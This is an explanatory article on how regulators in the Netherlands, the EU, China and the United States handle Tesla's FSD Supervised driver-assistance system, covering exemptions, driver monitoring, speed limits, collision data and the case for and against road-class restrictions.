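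In the European Union, a maker needs approval before it can sell a system, and Article 39 of the EU's approval law provides a route for new technology that doesn't fit UN Regulation 171. Tesla asked for five exemptions:

1. On highways, the car may start manoeuvres by itself and need not ask for hands on the wheel, provided that it can monitor the driver visually.
2. The same applies on all other roads.
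3. The car may start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive or has just warned them.
4. It may take bends faster than the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration allows.
5. In certain cases, it may exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

Because the first two requests were separate, a regulator could have granted hands-free driving on highways and refused it in town. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Ford's Article 39 approval covers hands-free driving on motorways only. But RDW didn't limit FSD to motorways when it approved the system on 10 April 2026, the date given in The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that RDW's head of type approvals said owners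 could use it in all road conditions, including narrow streets and paths used by cyclists.

The third request conflicts with the idea of stricter attention checks in town. A cautious design would delay a lane change until the driver looked up, but Tesla wants the car to be allowed to change lanes without waiting. RDW's public explanations don't list the exemptions it granted. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, complains that drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit, so RDW probably granted at least part of the fifth request.

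Tesla supports that request with 708 European samples in which FSD drove above the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This is evidence that FSD speeds when the traffic around it does, which won't persuade a regulator who wants all drivers to slow down.

RDW requires the driver to watch the road and be able to take the wheel immediately. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the car temporarily blocks them from switching the system on. RDW's explanations don't mention a mandatory lesson or test for owners, though Tesla's filing describes driver education as one of the system's safety pillars and refers to teaching materials in an annex.

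The regulator has also increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, reports that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At FSD's overall rate in North America, about three major collisions would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none would be about 5%. The Dutch record may therefore be better, but RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, give the mix of roads, or say whether FSD was on for the whole distance. The distance also averages only about 600 km per car, too little to show how owners behave once they are used to the system.

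In April, RDW called FSD safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring, but by June it said "at least as safe". It also warns that the American and European versions aren't comparable, so American collision rates are limited evidence of FSD's safety on European streets.

### The vote in Brussels

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval on their own roads. Nearly a dozen had done so by late November, and Italy was the most populous of them, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Not all of these decisions are independent evidence of safety. Slovenia, for instance, recognised the approval without testing the system itself, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*.

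Some northern countries were more hesitant. In June, Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was still examining the system, and Sweden had indicated that it might vote against it over speed limits, according to ETSC. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) lists further Nordic concerns about icy roads, fast rural roads and moose. Restricting the system by road class alone wouldn't solve these problems, because they depend on particular conditions.

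ETSC also cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data, and did more than 1,000 test runs of its own. The dispute affects the argument about restriction because Tesla's filing is the main public source of FSD's collision rates by road class.

The EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* says a yes vote would oblige the European Commission to bring Regulation 171 into line, so hands-free driving in towns could become normal under the general rules, including for other makers' cars.

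### China and the United States

The three categories in China's mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, don't correspond to highways and city streets, although route-following systems are the most likely to encounter intersections. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that authorities will assess systems through track tests, road trials and document reviews. If the standard requires route-following systems to disengage before intersections, as another Gasgoo article claims, it would restrict city driving far more than the Dutch approval does.

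The standard also covers user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). The training could be anything from a video to a test the owner must pass before the system unlocks. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that the April draft allowed a temporary lockout after repeated driving with hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, but this is weak evidence about the final text.

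The United States has no federal rule that confines Level 2 systems to particular roads. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. The Department of Transportation has published four versions of an automated vehicle policy, all about Levels 3 to 5. In March 2026 the NTSB asked the department for Level 2 guidelines and asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring. NHTSA had hoped to develop a monitoring standard with SAE International, but told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA could do the work alone.

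| | Limits by road | Attention and lockout | Owner training | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Restricts manoeuvres that the car starts itself | Requests for hands on the wheel, warnings | Information only | In force |
| Dutch approval of FSD | None by road class | Eyes monitored, temporary lockout | No compulsory test mentioned | Valid in the Netherlands and countries that recognise it |
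| China | By function, possibly with a stop before intersections | Lockout in the draft | Required, form unclear | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| United States, federal | None | No performance standard | None | Investigations and recalls after sale |

### The case against restriction

If supervised driving is safer than manual driving on the same street, keeping the system off that street will cause crashes. In the first ten months of 2025, North American owners drove 505 million miles on urban collectors and local roads with FSD on and had 211 major collisions. At the manual rates for those roads, they would have had about 403 over the same distance. If Tesla's comparison is fair, banning FSD on those roads would have added about 190 major collisions. With the earlier allowances for easier miles and for crashes outside Tesla's five-second window, a ban would still have added almost 90.

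ETSC replies that independent research has found no evidence that this kind of assistance makes driving safer than the crash-avoidance technology already required in Europe. Tesla's comparison addresses that point, because its manually driven cars also had such technology, but the comparison isn't independent. The available figures don't justify a blanket ban in towns, but they are too weak to rule out a ban on a less capable system.

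A narrower restriction could help even if FSD has a lower collision rate on average. Suppose drivers who kept ignoring warnings accounted for 10% of those town miles and 40% of the collisions. Their rate would be 1.67 per million miles, about twice the manual average of 0.80, while everyone else's would be 0.28. Suspending only these drivers would prevent about 44 collisions if they drove by hand as well as the average owner, but people who ignore warnings may also drive badly by hand. Tesla could test whether suspensions prevent collisions by comparing drivers who had just enough warnings to be suspended with those who had one fewer, and counting all their later collisions, whether FSD was on or off.

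Maps also contain errors, so a geofence can block the system on a suitable road or allow it on one that has become dangerous. The second mistake is much worse because it can put the driver in a work zone at highway speed, whereas a wrong refusal only means that she drives by hand, as she would in a car without the system. When the map and the cameras disagree, the car can therefore follow the more restrictive of the two, for example by using the lower speed limit. It could also require them to agree on its position for several seconds before allowing the system to switch on. These precautions would reduce dangerous errors but cause more refusals, and they wouldn't help if both sources were wrong.

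Drivers may also assume that a road is safe because the system lets them switch it on. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey in which the share of owners comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the maker, and was highest among users of GM's Super Cruise, which has a geofence. Super Cruise also lets people take their hands off the wheel, so the survey can't show that the geofence caused their confidence. In WardsAuto's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving approved for public roads in The Netherlands*, an engineer at the British testing organisation Thatcham Research warns that long stretches of smooth driving can also give drivers a false sense of security.

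Removing the geofence wouldn't solve this problem, because drivers would take a system that is available on every road as permission to use it on every road. In Delray Beach, the car let its driver use Autopilot on a road with driveways, although its manual excluded such roads. A geofence at least stops overconfident drivers from using the system where there is crossing traffic, but on permitted roads they still need a monitoring system that detects when they stop watching.
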